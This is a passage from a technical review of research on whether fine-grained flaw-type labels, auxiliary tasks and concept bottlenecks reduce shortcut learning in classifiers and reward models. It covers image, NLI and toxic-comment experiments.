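When length and the feature disagree, length is always the stronger evidence, so the best possible classifier for this data gives the same verdicts as length alone, even though it also uses the feature. For the classifier to reject a long flawed answer, a feature that catches 80% of flaws would have to appear in fewer than about 4% of sound answers. For it to accept a short sound answer, the feature's absence would have to be equally strong evidence, which requires the feature to catch about 95% of flaws. Type labels may well give a network useful content features that are still too weak to outweigh a strong cue.

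### A theory of common and rare features

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed theory of why finer labels help. In its example, ear shape is a common feature because it distinguishes most cats from most dogs, and each breed also has rarer features of its own. A network trained only on the labels "cat" and "dog" can reach a low loss by learning ear shape and then fail on a close-up of fur.

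The mathematical version has two superclasses, each with k subclasses, and every input consists of many patches. In an easy sample, about equal numbers of patches contain the superclass's common feature and the subclass's own feature, and the rest are noise. In a hard sample, noise replaces the common-feature patches, a few patches also contain a faint trace of the other superclass's common feature, and one patch contains unusually strong noise. A network with one hidden layer learns from easy samples only, using stochastic gradient descent.

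Hong and colleagues prove two results about this network as the dimension d of the patches grows:

- With coarse labels, the error on easy test samples approaches zero, but the error on hard ones stays above a fixed constant. Longer training doesn't help, within any time polynomial in d.
- With subclass labels, the error approaches zero on both easy and hard samples.

The proof tracks the hidden neurons that detect each feature. At the start of training, the network responds about equally to all features. Under coarse labels, each feature specific to one of a superclass's k subclasses appears in only one in k of the superclass's samples, so its detectors strengthen about k times more slowly than those for the common feature. The common feature soon brings the loss close to zero, and the training signal fades before the subclass detectors can become as strong. With 20 subclasses, they end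 up about a twentieth as strong. Under fine labels, each subclass has its own output. Its feature is as frequent among its examples as the common one, so both sets of detectors strengthen at about the same rate.

The theorems assume error-free labels, uncorrelated features of equal strength, and the same labelling rule in training and testing. The number of subclasses must grow with d, but no faster than d^0.4. A list of four or eight flaw types is short by this standard, and coarse training would weaken each type's features but not eliminate them. The verdict comes from the highest subclass score on each side, not the sum. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that training only on easy samples exaggerates the effect, since real datasets contain some hard ones.

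The common feature in this theory is a real property of the class, whereas a spurious cue can point to the wrong class. In the theory's hard samples, the common feature is missing and the opposing one is faint. A long flawed answer is a harder test, because its length favours "sound" at full strength. According to the proof, a network trained on subclasses responds about equally to common and subclass features. A full-strength cue for "sound" and a real flaw feature would then roughly cancel out. This is an inference from the proof, and no theorem covers the case, but it suggests that the theory better supports accuracy when a cue is absent than when it misleads.

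### One undivided class of sound answers

In the theory, both superclasses have subclasses, but flaw labels usually divide only the flawed answers and leave "sound" as a single class. The "sound" output is then, in effect, trained on coarse labels. It could learn whatever most sound answers share, such as being long, while the outputs for flaw types learn about content. The model might then judge long flawed answers better but still mark short sound ones as flawed. The corresponding errors in a safety classifier would be false alarms on harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

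Sound answers may also have no distinguishing features except the absence of flaws. The network would then need flaw detectors reliable enough that finding no flaw is evidence of soundness, which is the 95% requirement in the earlier calculation. A developer could divide sound answers into subclasses too, perhaps by subject or kind of request. That would help only if those subclasses had features that flawed answers lack, and dividing by subject might just teach the network to recognise subjects.

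### Evidence from image classifiers

Most experiments on this procedure use photographs. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained networks on subclasses, mapped each predicted subclass to its coarse class, and compared the results with those of networks trained directly on the coarse classes. Subclass labels raised accuracy from 98.42% to 99.20% for animals against vehicles and from 89.65% to 93.15% for fruit against vegetables, but made no difference on a task with 20 coarse classes. On three two-way tasks, training on subclasses with less than 40% of the images beat coarse training with all of them.

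Chen and colleagues' explanation is close to the hypothesis about flaw labels. If every cat in the training photographs has whiskers and no dog does, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs can rely on whiskers alone, and it will misjudge a cat whose whiskers are out of view. A network trained to tell breeds apart has to learn about ears and tails as well. But they tested accuracy on ordinary photographs and did not collect photographs of cats without visible whiskers, so the gains don't show that the networks relied less on any particular cue.

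The researchers ruled out extra capacity as the explanation, since adding a layer to the coarse network did not produce comparable gains on the two-way tasks. The subclass labels also had to be accurate. When the researchers randomised 3% of them while keeping every coarse label correct, the gain for animals against vehicles shrank from 0.78 to 0.13 points. With 10% randomised, it became a loss of 0.30 points. Flaw types are less clear-cut than cats and trucks, and annotators could easily disagree on more than 10% of cases.

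Hong and colleagues found similar limits when they trained networks on subclasses of plants and animals and then fine-tuned them to recognise 11 broad groups. Errors fell as the number of subclasses rose to about 1,000, then increased as the subclasses became finer. Random subclass labels gave the worst results. Automatic clusters formed separately within each broad group worked much better than clusters formed across the whole dataset, which could mix the groups. Because the networks were fine-tuned on the broad groups, these results concern the features learned from subclasses, not the sum of subclass probabilities.

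In a larger experiment on general photographs, finer labels in the first training stage also led to better results in the second. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), reports a test with only about 1,000 coarse classes in the first stage. The network barely beat one trained only on the second stage's data, although the first stage had about ten times as many images. *Your "Flamingo" Is My "Bird"* (Chang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) also found that finer bird labels improved a coarser classifier, though it used separate output layers for the two levels.

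### When subclass labels lower accuracy

Pirovano and colleagues tested how general the benefit is and found that it can reverse. They took eight classes from each of four image datasets (handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters, fashion items, and photographs of animals and vehicles) and grouped each set of eight into two coarse classes of four. They then compared small networks trained on the two coarse classes with networks trained on all eight, whose probabilities they summed within each coarse class. Each comparison used 30 runs.

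On the Japanese characters, subclass training was better than coarse training with little data and worse with a lot. The other three datasets showed the same reversal, as did a set of map measurements for predicting forest type. With the amount of data fixed, subclass training did better in larger networks and worse in smaller ones. The number of parameters per training example mattered most, although the crossover point varied between datasets.

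Training accuracy helps explain the reversal. When subclass training won, both networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so its advantage came from better generalisation. When it lost, its verdicts had become less accurate even on the training data. A small network that has to separate eight classes can do so at the expense of verdict accuracy. Pirovano and colleagues also split the loss into a verdict term and a type term. With little data, many solutions fit the verdicts, and the type term favours those that also separate the subclasses. With more data, the data already constrain the solution tightly, and the type term can make its verdicts worse. The researchers propose multiplying the type term by a weight of at most 1, but have not tested this.

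This result is compatible with the theorem of Hong and colleagues, in which coarse training fails on hard samples however long it runs. The theorem allows no hard samples in training and tests them separately, whereas Pirovano and colleagues drew training and test examples from the same datasets, so more training data also meant more unusual cases to learn from. Their networks were also small enough for the additional classes to be a burden.

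### Boundary redundancy

The benefit of subclass training also depends on how the coarse classes are chosen. Pirovano and colleagues regrouped the same photographs in several ways. Subclass training never beat coarse training when a grouping kept similar things together, such as cats and dogs against cars and trucks. It was much more useful when the grouping mixed them, as in cats and trucks against dogs and cars. Subclass training did consistently better with the most mixed grouping, while an intermediate one showed the usual reversal as data grew.

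They explain the difference by boundary redundancy, their term for the extent to which separating the subclasses requires boundaries that the coarse task doesn't need. Wheels and paws are enough to tell vehicles from animals, so the boundary between cats and dogs is redundant for that task, but it isn't redundant for a coarse task that puts cats and dogs in different classes.

To vary redundancy, the researchers placed points on concentric circles and alternated the coarse label from one circle to the next. If each circle is its own subclass, the subclass boundaries and the coarse boundaries coincide, and redundancy is zero. Reassigning 30% of each circle's points to another subclass with the same coarse label raises redundancy to 0.3. The verdicts became less accurate as redundancy rose. With large training sets, subclass training beat coarse training only when redundancy was low. At zero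 redundancy, it never did worse than coarse training. The subclass and coarse networks had matching parameter counts, so capacity doesn't explain the result.

Pirovano and colleagues found no general way to measure redundancy in real data, but they tried two substitutes on regrouped fashion items. The accuracy of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the coarse task had a correlation of −0.62 with the gain from subclass labels. The silhouette score, which measures how close items are to their own coarse class compared with the other one, had a correlation of −0.43 with that gain. Both correlations suggest that subclass labels help less when the coarse task is easy, though each measure leaves most of the variation in the gain unexplained.

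The results of Chen and colleagues agree only in part. Subclass labels helped their networks tell animals from vehicles, a task on which the small networks of Pirovano and colleagues gained nothing. Network size may be the reason, as Chen and colleagues used 11.1 million parameters for 50,000 images. The gain was 0.78 points with the natural grouping and between 0.91 and 2.78 points when they scrambled the groups in nine other ways. Boundary redundancy also predicts a larger gain for scrambled groups.

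Pirovano and colleagues also tested three convolutional networks, the usual type for images. All three benefited more from subclass labels when redundancy was low. But in the largest, AlexNet, the trend with size reversed, and the advantage of subclass labels shrank once parameters greatly outnumbered examples. The researchers can't yet explain why. Overseers built from large language models also have far more parameters than training examples, and unlike these networks, they start from pretrained features. The crossover points found in small image networks are therefore a poor guide to them.

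Boundary redundancy gives mixed predictions for flaw labels. With eight flaw types and one sound class, 28 of the 36 pairs of classes share a verdict, compared with 12 of 28 in the design with four classes on each side. By this crude count, leaving the sound class undivided makes a larger share of the boundaries redundant. But a factual error often looks more like a correct statement than like an irrelevant reply. The difficult boundaries may therefore be between each flaw type and similar sound responses, as in the scrambled groups, and learning them would help predict the verdict.

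If length alone predicts the verdict 95% of the time, the coarse task will be easy for a linear classifier with access to length, and the fashion-item correlation would predict little gain from finer labels. That prediction concerns accuracy on ordinary test data, where the length cue still works. Pirovano and colleagues mention that finer labels might prevent shortcut learning, but they did not measure worst-group accuracy or the effect of changing a cue.

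### Subclasses missing from training

A list of flaw types will never be complete. A reward model trained on factual errors and irrelevance may later score an answer with an invented citation, and it will classify that answer as flawed only if it assigns enough total probability to the types it was trained on. In the earlier example with separate feature detectors, an unlisted flaw that triggers none of them gets a flaw probability of 0.026. So finer labels could make a model worse at detecting unfamiliar flaws if its detectors are too specific, or better if they respond to something that flaws have in common.

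*BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) tests this kind of generalisation. It groups the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into superclasses, then splits the subclasses of each superclass at random between training and testing. A network might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then have to recognise Dalmatians. Networks' accuracy fell by more than 30% on the new subclasses in most cases, whereas people sorting the same images into two groups did only slightly worse. Methods designed to make networks more robust, such as training on distorted images, raised the share of their accuracy that networks kept by no more than a few percentage points.

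Retraining only the output layer on images of the new subclasses raised accuracy considerably, so the networks already had useful features that their output layers weren't using well. A network that learns flaw features but bases its verdict on length could fail in the same way. Santurkar and colleagues did not compare fine and coarse training labels, but their design could easily be adapted to do so by holding out a few flaw types for testing.

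Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift*, used three of these tests to study labels at several levels of a hierarchy. Their network predicts a broad category first and narrower ones at later outputs. Each narrower output learns only from examples that all the broader outputs classified correctly. In the formula

loss at level l = cross-entropy at level l × V,

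V is 1 for those examples and 0 for the rest. The table shows accuracy on the unseen subclasses.

| Test | Standard training | Hierarchical training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living things, 17 classes | 57.02% | 60.53% | 3.51 |
| Non-living things, 26 classes | 42.06% | 42.93% | 0.87 |
| Mixed, 30 classes | 49.62% | 50.32% | 0.70 |

On living things, an older method that used the same hierarchy without the filter V reached 58.80%, so the additional labels account for only part of the largest gain. The other two gains are below one point, and each comes from three runs with no measure of spread. Even the best result on living things was more than 30 points below the 93.17% that the same network reached on familiar subclasses.

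Mukherjee and colleagues added categories broader than the ones they tested, such as "mammal" above "carnivore", and hid the subclass labels from the network. For flaws, the equivalent would be adding a level above the verdict. They showed that a hierarchy of labels can help with unseen subclasses, but they didn't test training on subclasses and summing the outputs.

### What the finer labels separate

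Fine-grained labels can also describe how a classifier reaches its predictions, rather than the kind of object or flaw. In *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) first train a classifier in the usual way, automatically detect attributes in the images, and estimate how likely the classifier is to exploit the link between each attribute and a class. From this they derive labels for the different ways the classifier reaches its predictions, and they retrain it to distinguish them. This reduced reliance on spurious correlations in five real-world datasets, without anyone listing the correlations in advance.

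This result is direct evidence that finer labels can reduce shortcut use, but the labels were designed to expose the shortcut. A label such as "factual error" doesn't show whether the model judged the answer by its length, so the result is weak evidence that labeling ordinary flaw types would help. It is also a reason to check whether a set of flaw types separates cases where a cue such as length gives the right verdict from cases where it doesn't.

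Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, studied another kind of detail, the size of the boxes that annotators draw around symptoms, in a dataset with six grape diseases. The boxes for mosaic virus usually covered whole leaves, with a median area of 43% of the image. Those for the other five diseases marked individual lesions or small patches, with medians between 0.6% and 8%. Mosaic virus had the fewest training boxes, yet the detector scored highest on it. Wang then ran the detector on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato, which can't contain grape diseases. Mosaic virus made up 65.7% of the false detections but only 4.9% of the training boxes.

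To test whether box size was responsible, Wang shrank every mosaic box to its central quarter and retrained the detector. False detections of mosaic virus in the other crops fell by 66%, from 5,379 to 1,805 on reduced-resolution images. Performance on the other five diseases stayed within normal variation between runs. Judged only by its score for mosaic virus on grape images, the detector did better with the original labels (0.76 versus 0.46), perhaps partly because small boxes are harder to match.

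Wang also tried the reverse, replacing the small boxes for black rot with one large box per image. If coarse boxes alone created the shortcut, false detections of black rot should have appeared in the other crops, but there were none. Box size affected the strength of an existing shortcut but didn't determine which disease the detector wrongly reported. Removing mosaic virus from the dataset didn't solve the problem either, as false detections of two other diseases increased.

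Each of these retraining experiments was run only once, and box size is more like the location of a flaw than its type. The training set also contained almost no healthy plants, which Wang considers a likely reason for the many false detections, though not for their concentration in one class. A detector trained on such data can learn much about how diseases differ from one another but very little about how a diseased plant differs from a healthy one. Labeling flaws by type would leave the same gap if the dataset contained few sound answers.

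## Predicting the flaw type as an additional task

When the flaw type is an auxiliary task, the output layers for verdict and type, or heads, share one body, and training minimises

L(θ, w, u) = L_verdict(θ, w) + λ · L_type(θ, u),

where θ stands for the weights of the shared layers, w for those of the verdict head and u for those of the type head. The number λ sets how much the type loss counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary coarse training, while a very large λ makes the shared layers serve the type task at the verdict's expense. Developers usually try a few values of λ and compare the results on held-out data. If they compare only average accuracy, they may not pick the value that reduces shortcut use most.

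The type loss can skip examples without a type label, so a developer can label types for a tenth of the data and still train on all of it. If each type gets its own yes-or-no output, the model can also predict several flaws in the same answer. Reward models with a head for each quality attribute are a related design, as is WildGuard's joint training.

### How the type loss reaches the verdict

One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes the weights like this:

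θ ← θ − η(∇_θ L_verdict + λ ∇_θ L_type)

w ← w − η ∇_w L_verdict

The type loss appears only in the first line. It can strengthen a feature in the shared layers, but only the verdict loss determines how much weight the verdict head gives that feature.

A toy network shows how the two interact. Let each answer have a length cue ℓ (+1 if short, −1 if long) and a content feature c (+1 if flawed, −1 if sound). The shared layer multiplies them by learned strengths a_ℓ and a_c, and the verdict head computes p(flawed) = σ(w_ℓ a_ℓ ℓ + w_c a_c c). The verdict loss then pushes w_c upward with a force equal to the average of

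(y − p) · a_c · c.

The type labels can help the verdict by making w_c grow faster. If the type task has made a_c four times larger, w_c grows four times as fast.

The force also depends on y − p, the error that remains. Suppose length predicts the verdict 95% of the time and the verdict head has so far learned only that, giving short answers p = 0.95 and long ones p = 0.05. The force on w_c is then

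a_c × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.095 a_c.

Half of this force comes from the 5% of answers where length misleads. Without those answers, the network could grow ever more confident in verdicts based on length, and the force would fade towards zero whatever the value of a_c. The type task could then help only by strengthening the content feature early, before the network had used length to reduce the verdict loss.

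The type head can also use length, because with yes-or-no outputs, sound answers are negative examples of every type, and any cue for soundness helps predict that a type is absent. If half the answers are flawed and the four types are equally common, knowing the length lowers the best achievable loss on each type output from 0.377 to 0.308 nats. A developer can remove this incentive by computing the type loss on flawed answers only. But then, as with output classes, the features the model learns from this loss may not separate flawed answers from sound ones.

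*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a shortcut left too little training signal for language models to learn the intended task. The models were trained on an artificial task of finding a path through a graph, but learned to follow edges instead. According to the paper, shortcuts of this kind are unlikely in natural language.

### Reconstruction as the additional task

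Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, measured how an additional task affects worst-group accuracy. Their network's additional task is to reconstruct its input from a damaged copy, which requires no extra labels, rather than to predict a flaw type.

They begin with a linear model and artificial data. Each input has a core feature, with mean equal to the label y = ±1 and variance 0.6, and a spurious feature, with mean equal to another attribute s = ±1 and variance 0.1. In 900 of the 1,000 training examples, s equals y. Because the spurious feature is less noisy, a linear classifier tends to rely on it and does badly on examples where s and y differ.

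For the auxiliary task, the researchers add noise with a variance of 1 to both features and train the model to recover the originals. If it recovers each feature separately, the best multiplier for a feature with variance σ² is

(σ² + 1) / (σ² + 1 + noise variance),

which is 0.62 for the core feature and 0.52 for the spurious one. Reconstruction therefore gives more weight to the core feature, simply because that feature varies more.

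This preference affects the main task only if strengthening one feature in the shared layer weakens the other. Kulkarni and colleagues fixed the total strength of the two features in that layer at either 0.1 or 10 and gave the reconstruction loss ten times the weight of the main loss. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Total strength 0.1 | Total strength 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task only | 64.15% | 48.30% |
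| Main task and reconstruction | 94.02% | 0.0% |

At a total strength of 10, the layer can encode both features well enough for reconstruction, and the classifier can still rely on the spurious one. In this setting, adding the second task greatly reduced performance on the worst group.

The variance argument does not apply to flaw types, because training a model to predict the type strengthens whatever features distinguish the types. A large language model does have ample capacity to represent both an answer's length and its errors, so the point about capacity probably still holds.

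On real data, Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to fill in masked words or image patches alongside the main task. They limited capacity indirectly, with a penalty on the absolute size of the shared features:

L = L_main + α_aux · L_aux + α_reg · (‖h_main‖₁ + ‖h_aux‖₁),

where h is the output of the shared body. They tried 0.37, 1 and 2.7 for each of the two weights. The spurious cues were mentions of demographic groups in toxic comments, negation words in sentence pairs, and land or water backgrounds in photographs of birds. The table gives worst-group accuracy when the researchers used group labels to choose among trained models. Just Train Twice is a method that retrains with more weight on the examples a first model got wrong, and group DRO also uses group labels in training.

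| Method | Toxic comments | Sentence pairs | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 61.3% | 67.6% | 85.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.8% | 67.5% | 85.9% |
| Reconstruction and penalty | 68.2% | 69.7% | 87.5% |
| Group DRO | 69.9% | 78.0% | 93.9% |

The new method improves on standard training by 6.9, 2.1 and 2.1 points, and its standard deviations across five seeds are 3.2, 1.5 and 2.7 points. Only the first gain is clearly larger than the variation across seeds, and the standard training result in that comparison comes from another group's experiments.

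The researchers also tested reconstruction with and without the penalty, using the bird photographs and a 5% sample of the comments. On the birds, when no group labels were available, reconstruction alone left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 80.1%, and adding the penalty raised it to 83.3%. On the comments, reconstruction alone raised worst-group accuracy from 51.6% to 58.3%, but with the penalty it reached only 53.7%. Choosing among standard models by their worst-group accuracy on validation data, with no auxiliary task, raised it much further, to 67.4%.

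The choice of auxiliary task also mattered. Predicting the next word instead of masked ones gave a worst-group accuracy of 50.9% on the comments, slightly below standard training. On the birds, the method needed pretraining. Networks trained from scratch with reconstruction classified 1.7% of the worst group correctly, compared with 4.5% for standard training. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a network has to be reasonably good at the auxiliary task before that task can constrain the main one. An overseer built from a language model would have the advantage of already being pretrained.

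### Exceptions in the training data

The toy calculation suggests that an auxiliary task works largely through the examples that contradict a cue. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found this in an experiment with BERT and RoBERTa, which are small by current standards.

One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence implies another. In the training data, pairs that share most of their words are usually labelled "implies". The HANS challenge set contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" does not imply that the manager saw the tourists. The other task was to recognise questions with the same meaning. The PAWS challenge set includes pairs with the same words in a different order, such as a question asking whether all dogs are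 smart or some are dumb, and another asking whether all dogs are dumb or some are smart.

The auxiliary datasets for the first task were SNLI (another collection of implication pairs), QQP (the ordinary question pairs) and PAWS. For the second task, they were MNLI and SNLI (both implication datasets) and HANS. Each dataset had its own output layer, and all had equal weight in the loss. The table shows accuracy on the challenge sets, averaged over five runs.

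| Challenge set | Model | Main task only | With auxiliary datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | BERT | 62.5% | 68.2% |
| HANS | RoBERTa | 74.1% | 72.8% |
| PAWS | BERT | 36.1% | 45.9% |
| PAWS | RoBERTa | 42.6% | 51.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by a point or less.

Large, ordinary datasets from the other task helped most. Leaving out QQP lowered BERT's score on HANS by 5.0 points, while leaving out PAWS lowered it by 3.6 and leaving out SNLI by 1.3. Leaving out MNLI lowered BERT's score on PAWS by 3.6 points, but leaving out HANS, a dataset built to contradict a similar cue, lowered it by only 0.6.

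Tu and colleagues then used another ablation to find where the gain came from. The main training set's 364,000 question pairs included 228 that used the same words but differed in meaning. Removing them lowered BERT's accuracy on PAWS with auxiliary datasets from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% it had reached without those datasets. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the equivalent exceptions from the auxiliary MNLI data did no more harm than removing random examples. The auxiliary datasets had therefore helped BERT learn from a few exceptions in the main data, but otherwise taught it little about the pattern. The comparison lacks a single-task model trained without the same 228 pairs.

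Models can also learn more from exceptions without a second task. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, fine-tuned BERT on all the data and then again on only the hard examples. To find these, they trained a weak model that ignores word order and collected the examples it never learned, or learned and then forgot. Exceptions to the word-overlap cue were more common among these examples than in the data as a whole. The second round raised accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5% and on PAWS from 34.5% to 48.8%. A second round on the same number of random examples raised HANS accuracy only to 63.6%.

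These gains are at least as large as those from the auxiliary datasets, and they required no additional task. However, question-pair accuracy on ordinary data fell from 90.9% to 89.0%, whereas multi-task training had raised it slightly.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of extra labels. Tu and colleagues' auxiliary tasks added hundreds of thousands of new texts, whereas flaw types add labels to texts already in the training data. If the same mechanism applies, flaw types should help a reward model most when its training data include some long answers with flaws and some short answers without them, and should help little when the data include no such answers.

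No one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with today's much larger language models. Even in 2020, the benefit on HANS disappeared with RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data than BERT, although the benefit on PAWS remained. Larger models still learn shortcuts. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared three fine-tuning methods and found that performance often fell when the share of training data with a spurious cue rose from 10% to 90%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that 15 models that answer questions about images frequently relied on spurious cues. Its remedy, fine-tuning on synthetic examples, again changed the training examples rather than adding a task. It helped with cues absent from that training but somewhat reduced overall performance.

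### When one task's features mislead another

A second task can also make shortcuts worse. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a network that learns to recognise both cows and scenery. To recognise scenery, the network has to learn features for pasture. If the cows in the training pictures mostly stand in pastures, the cow classifier can use those features too, and it will then miss a cow by a river.

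Their theory has two yes-or-no tasks, A and B, each with its own relevant feature, F_A and F_B. The labels agree with probability m. The best possible prediction for task A then has log-odds

2β_A F_A + log[(m e^v + (1 − m) e^(−v)) / (m e^(−v) + (1 − m) e^v)], with v = β_B F_B,

where β_A and β_B measure how informative the features are. If m = 0.5, the second term is zero and F_B is irrelevant. At m = 0.9, a strong F_B shifts the log-odds of A by up to log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in either direction. The prediction goes wrong when the two labels stop agreeing.

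Training would also push a single-task network to use F_B if F_B were present in its input. Multi-task training adds an already computed version of F_B to the shared layers, where the head for A can use it directly.

Hu and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets in which the relationship between the labels changed after training. In one, each image contained two handwritten digits side by side, and each task was to name one of them. They measured shortcut use as the share of the output's sensitivity that came from irrelevant features. On the digits, multi-task training raised this share from 26.1% to 32.8% compared with single-task training, and lowered validation accuracy from 87.4% to 84.6%. On the other dataset, the share rose from 12.8% to 24.6% and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 88.2%. Training accuracy was slightly higher with two tasks on both datasets, so the networks were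 able to fit the training data.

Flaw types can have the same problem, because a flaw type always occurs together with the verdict "flawed". Suppose a network recognises dangerous instructions by their medical vocabulary, as in the earlier example. If few sound answers in the data are medical, the verdict head can use the same vocabulary to reject a correct answer about a safe dose.

The remedy that Hu and colleagues propose replaces the single shared body with several modules and learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each pairing of task and module. One penalty discourages the modules from carrying correlated information, and another pushes most of the weights towards zero. A third compares two environments, here the training and validation sets, in which the relationship between the tasks may differ:

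penalty = Σ over tasks t of the variance, across environments, of ∇_(A_t) R_t,

where A_t holds the weights that connect task t to the modules and R_t is its loss. If a module helps a task in one environment but not the other, the gradients differ and the penalty is large.

Across five datasets, the method improved performance by an average of 5.5% over ordinary multi-task training, or 3.0% without the third penalty. Single-task training was 2.7% worse than ordinary multi-task training on average but 3.3% better on the digits, so sharing features usually helped despite the risk. These figures measure performance, not shortcut use. Real datasets also do not record how the relationship between tasks changes.

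Inspecting one film-classification model gives more direct evidence. Before the remedy, the model relied on a module for children's films that responded to the words "strip" and "die". Afterwards, the corresponding module responded to words such as "Alice" and "Jungle". Applying the method to flaw types would require at least two datasets that differ in how flaw types and verdicts relate to surface features.

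### Naming the harm or naming the cue

Toxic-comment classifiers provide the closest tests of predicting the flaw type as an additional task. Google's Jigsaw unit published about 1.8 million online comments with labels for toxicity and for subtypes such as threat, insult and obscenity. For 405,130 of the comments, the labels also include the demographic groups mentioned. The known shortcut is to treat a mention of a frequently attacked group as a sign of toxicity, which gives "I am a gay person, ask me anything" a high toxicity score.

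Researchers measure this bias with versions of AUC computed on selected comments. Subgroup AUC uses only comments that mention a given group. BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that do not, and falls when the classifier raises false alarms about the group. To combine nine groups, the usual measure is a power mean,

M = ((1/9) Σ m_s^(−5))^(−1/5),

where m_s is the AUC for group s. This gives extra weight to badly served groups. With eight groups at 0.95 and one at 0.80, it is 0.924, while the ordinary average is 0.933.

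In *Investigating Bias In Automatic Toxic Comment Detection*, Kumar and Kumar (2021) trained two older kinds of network to predict toxicity subtypes as a second task. For the LSTM, which reads a comment word by word, overall AUC rose from 0.9627 to 0.9653 and average subgroup AUC from 0.8827 to 0.8841. For the convolutional network, overall AUC rose from 0.9614 to 0.9628 and average subgroup AUC from 0.8662 to 0.8770. BPSN AUC improved for six of the nine groups.

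The subtypes reduced the bias slightly at best. The study's combined bias measure improved by only 0.0012 and 0.0014, compared with 0.0030 from enlarging the LSTM from its smallest to its largest size. Kumar and Kumar point out that this measure includes overall AUC, so it can improve when the classifier merely becomes more accurate. They do not report variation between training runs.

*Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias* (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019) compared two options for the second task, predicting the subtype of harm and predicting which groups a comment mentions. The group labels mark the spurious cue instead of the harm.

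| Second task | Overall AUC | Combined subgroup AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9696 | 0.9322 |
| Toxicity subtypes | 0.9693 | 0.9317 |
| Groups mentioned | 0.9709 | 0.9407 |

Predicting subtypes brought no benefit. Vaidya and colleagues find this understandable because most subtypes have little to do with identity, and even "identity attack" does not distinguish between groups. Predicting which groups were mentioned did improve the bias measure, raising BPSN AUC by about 5 to 7% for gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people.

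The loss function could also explain that improvement. It gave triple weight to harmless comments that mention a group, which are the exceptions to the cue. The experiment did not include a model trained with this weighting but without the second task, so the two effects are hard to separate.

In *Reducing Unintended Identity Bias in Russian Hate Speech Detection*, Zueva, Kabirova and Kalaidin (2020) added a second task without such weighting. It predicted the class of identity-related word in a comment, such as sexism, nationalism or threats. On their own data, the combined bias AUC stayed at 0.60 for their main model and rose from 0.56 to 0.58 for a convolutional network. They also had a language model write 25,000 texts beginning with identity-related words, expecting most of them to be harmless. These counterexamples again helped more than the extra labels. Adding them raised the main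 model's bias AUC from 0.60 to 0.65 without the second task, and to 0.67 with it.

A reward model can use the same design. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) trained BERT to predict toxicity, its subtypes and four kinds of group identity. They left out the overall toxicity label for the first two rounds, so the shared layers learned the finer labels first. They then used the toxicity score as the reward for GPT-2, a small language model. The share of toxic prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 20 fell from 70% to 4%, and toxicity also fell on prompts about gender, race and religion. But none of the comparison methods used a reward model trained on toxicity alone, so we can't tell from this experiment what the additional tasks contributed.

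A model that learns to recognise a cue can still rely on it. Predicting which groups a comment mentions requires the shared layers to represent those groups clearly, and the verdict head can still use that representation. Doing so lowers the verdict loss, because about 19% of the Jigsaw comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with about 8% overall, which makes the odds of toxicity 2.7 times higher. A clear representation of identity also lets the verdict head treat "gay" separately from "gross and universally hated", as Vaidya and colleagues intended, but nothing in the joint loss requires it to.

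A developer can make the shared layers discard the identity cue by reversing the sign of the gradient from the group-prediction task, which trains those layers to make the groups harder to predict. The drawback of this adversarial training is that some verdicts depend on identity. For example, "I disagree with you because you are gay" is toxic because of its last word.

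## Making the verdict depend on the named flaw

An auxiliary type head can label every flaw correctly without affecting the verdict, because the verdict head can use other features. In a stricter design, the network scores each named flaw, and a second, usually much smaller model computes the verdict from those scores alone. In principle, the length of the chicken answer can't lead a reward model built this way to accept it, since length isn't on the list of flaws.

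### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) named the design and compared several ways to train it. The model has the form f(g(x)), where g scores an input x on a list of concepts, which here would be flaw types, and f turns those scores into a verdict.

- In independent training, g learns the types from the text, while f separately learns the verdict from the true type labels. The two meet only at run time, when f receives g's predictions.
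- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores, so it can adjust to g's mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn at once from the loss L_verdict(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_j(g_j(x), c_j), where c_j is the true label for type j and L_j is the loss for predicting it.

As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. With flaw types, independent training hardly needs to learn f, because any answer with a listed flaw counts as flawed.

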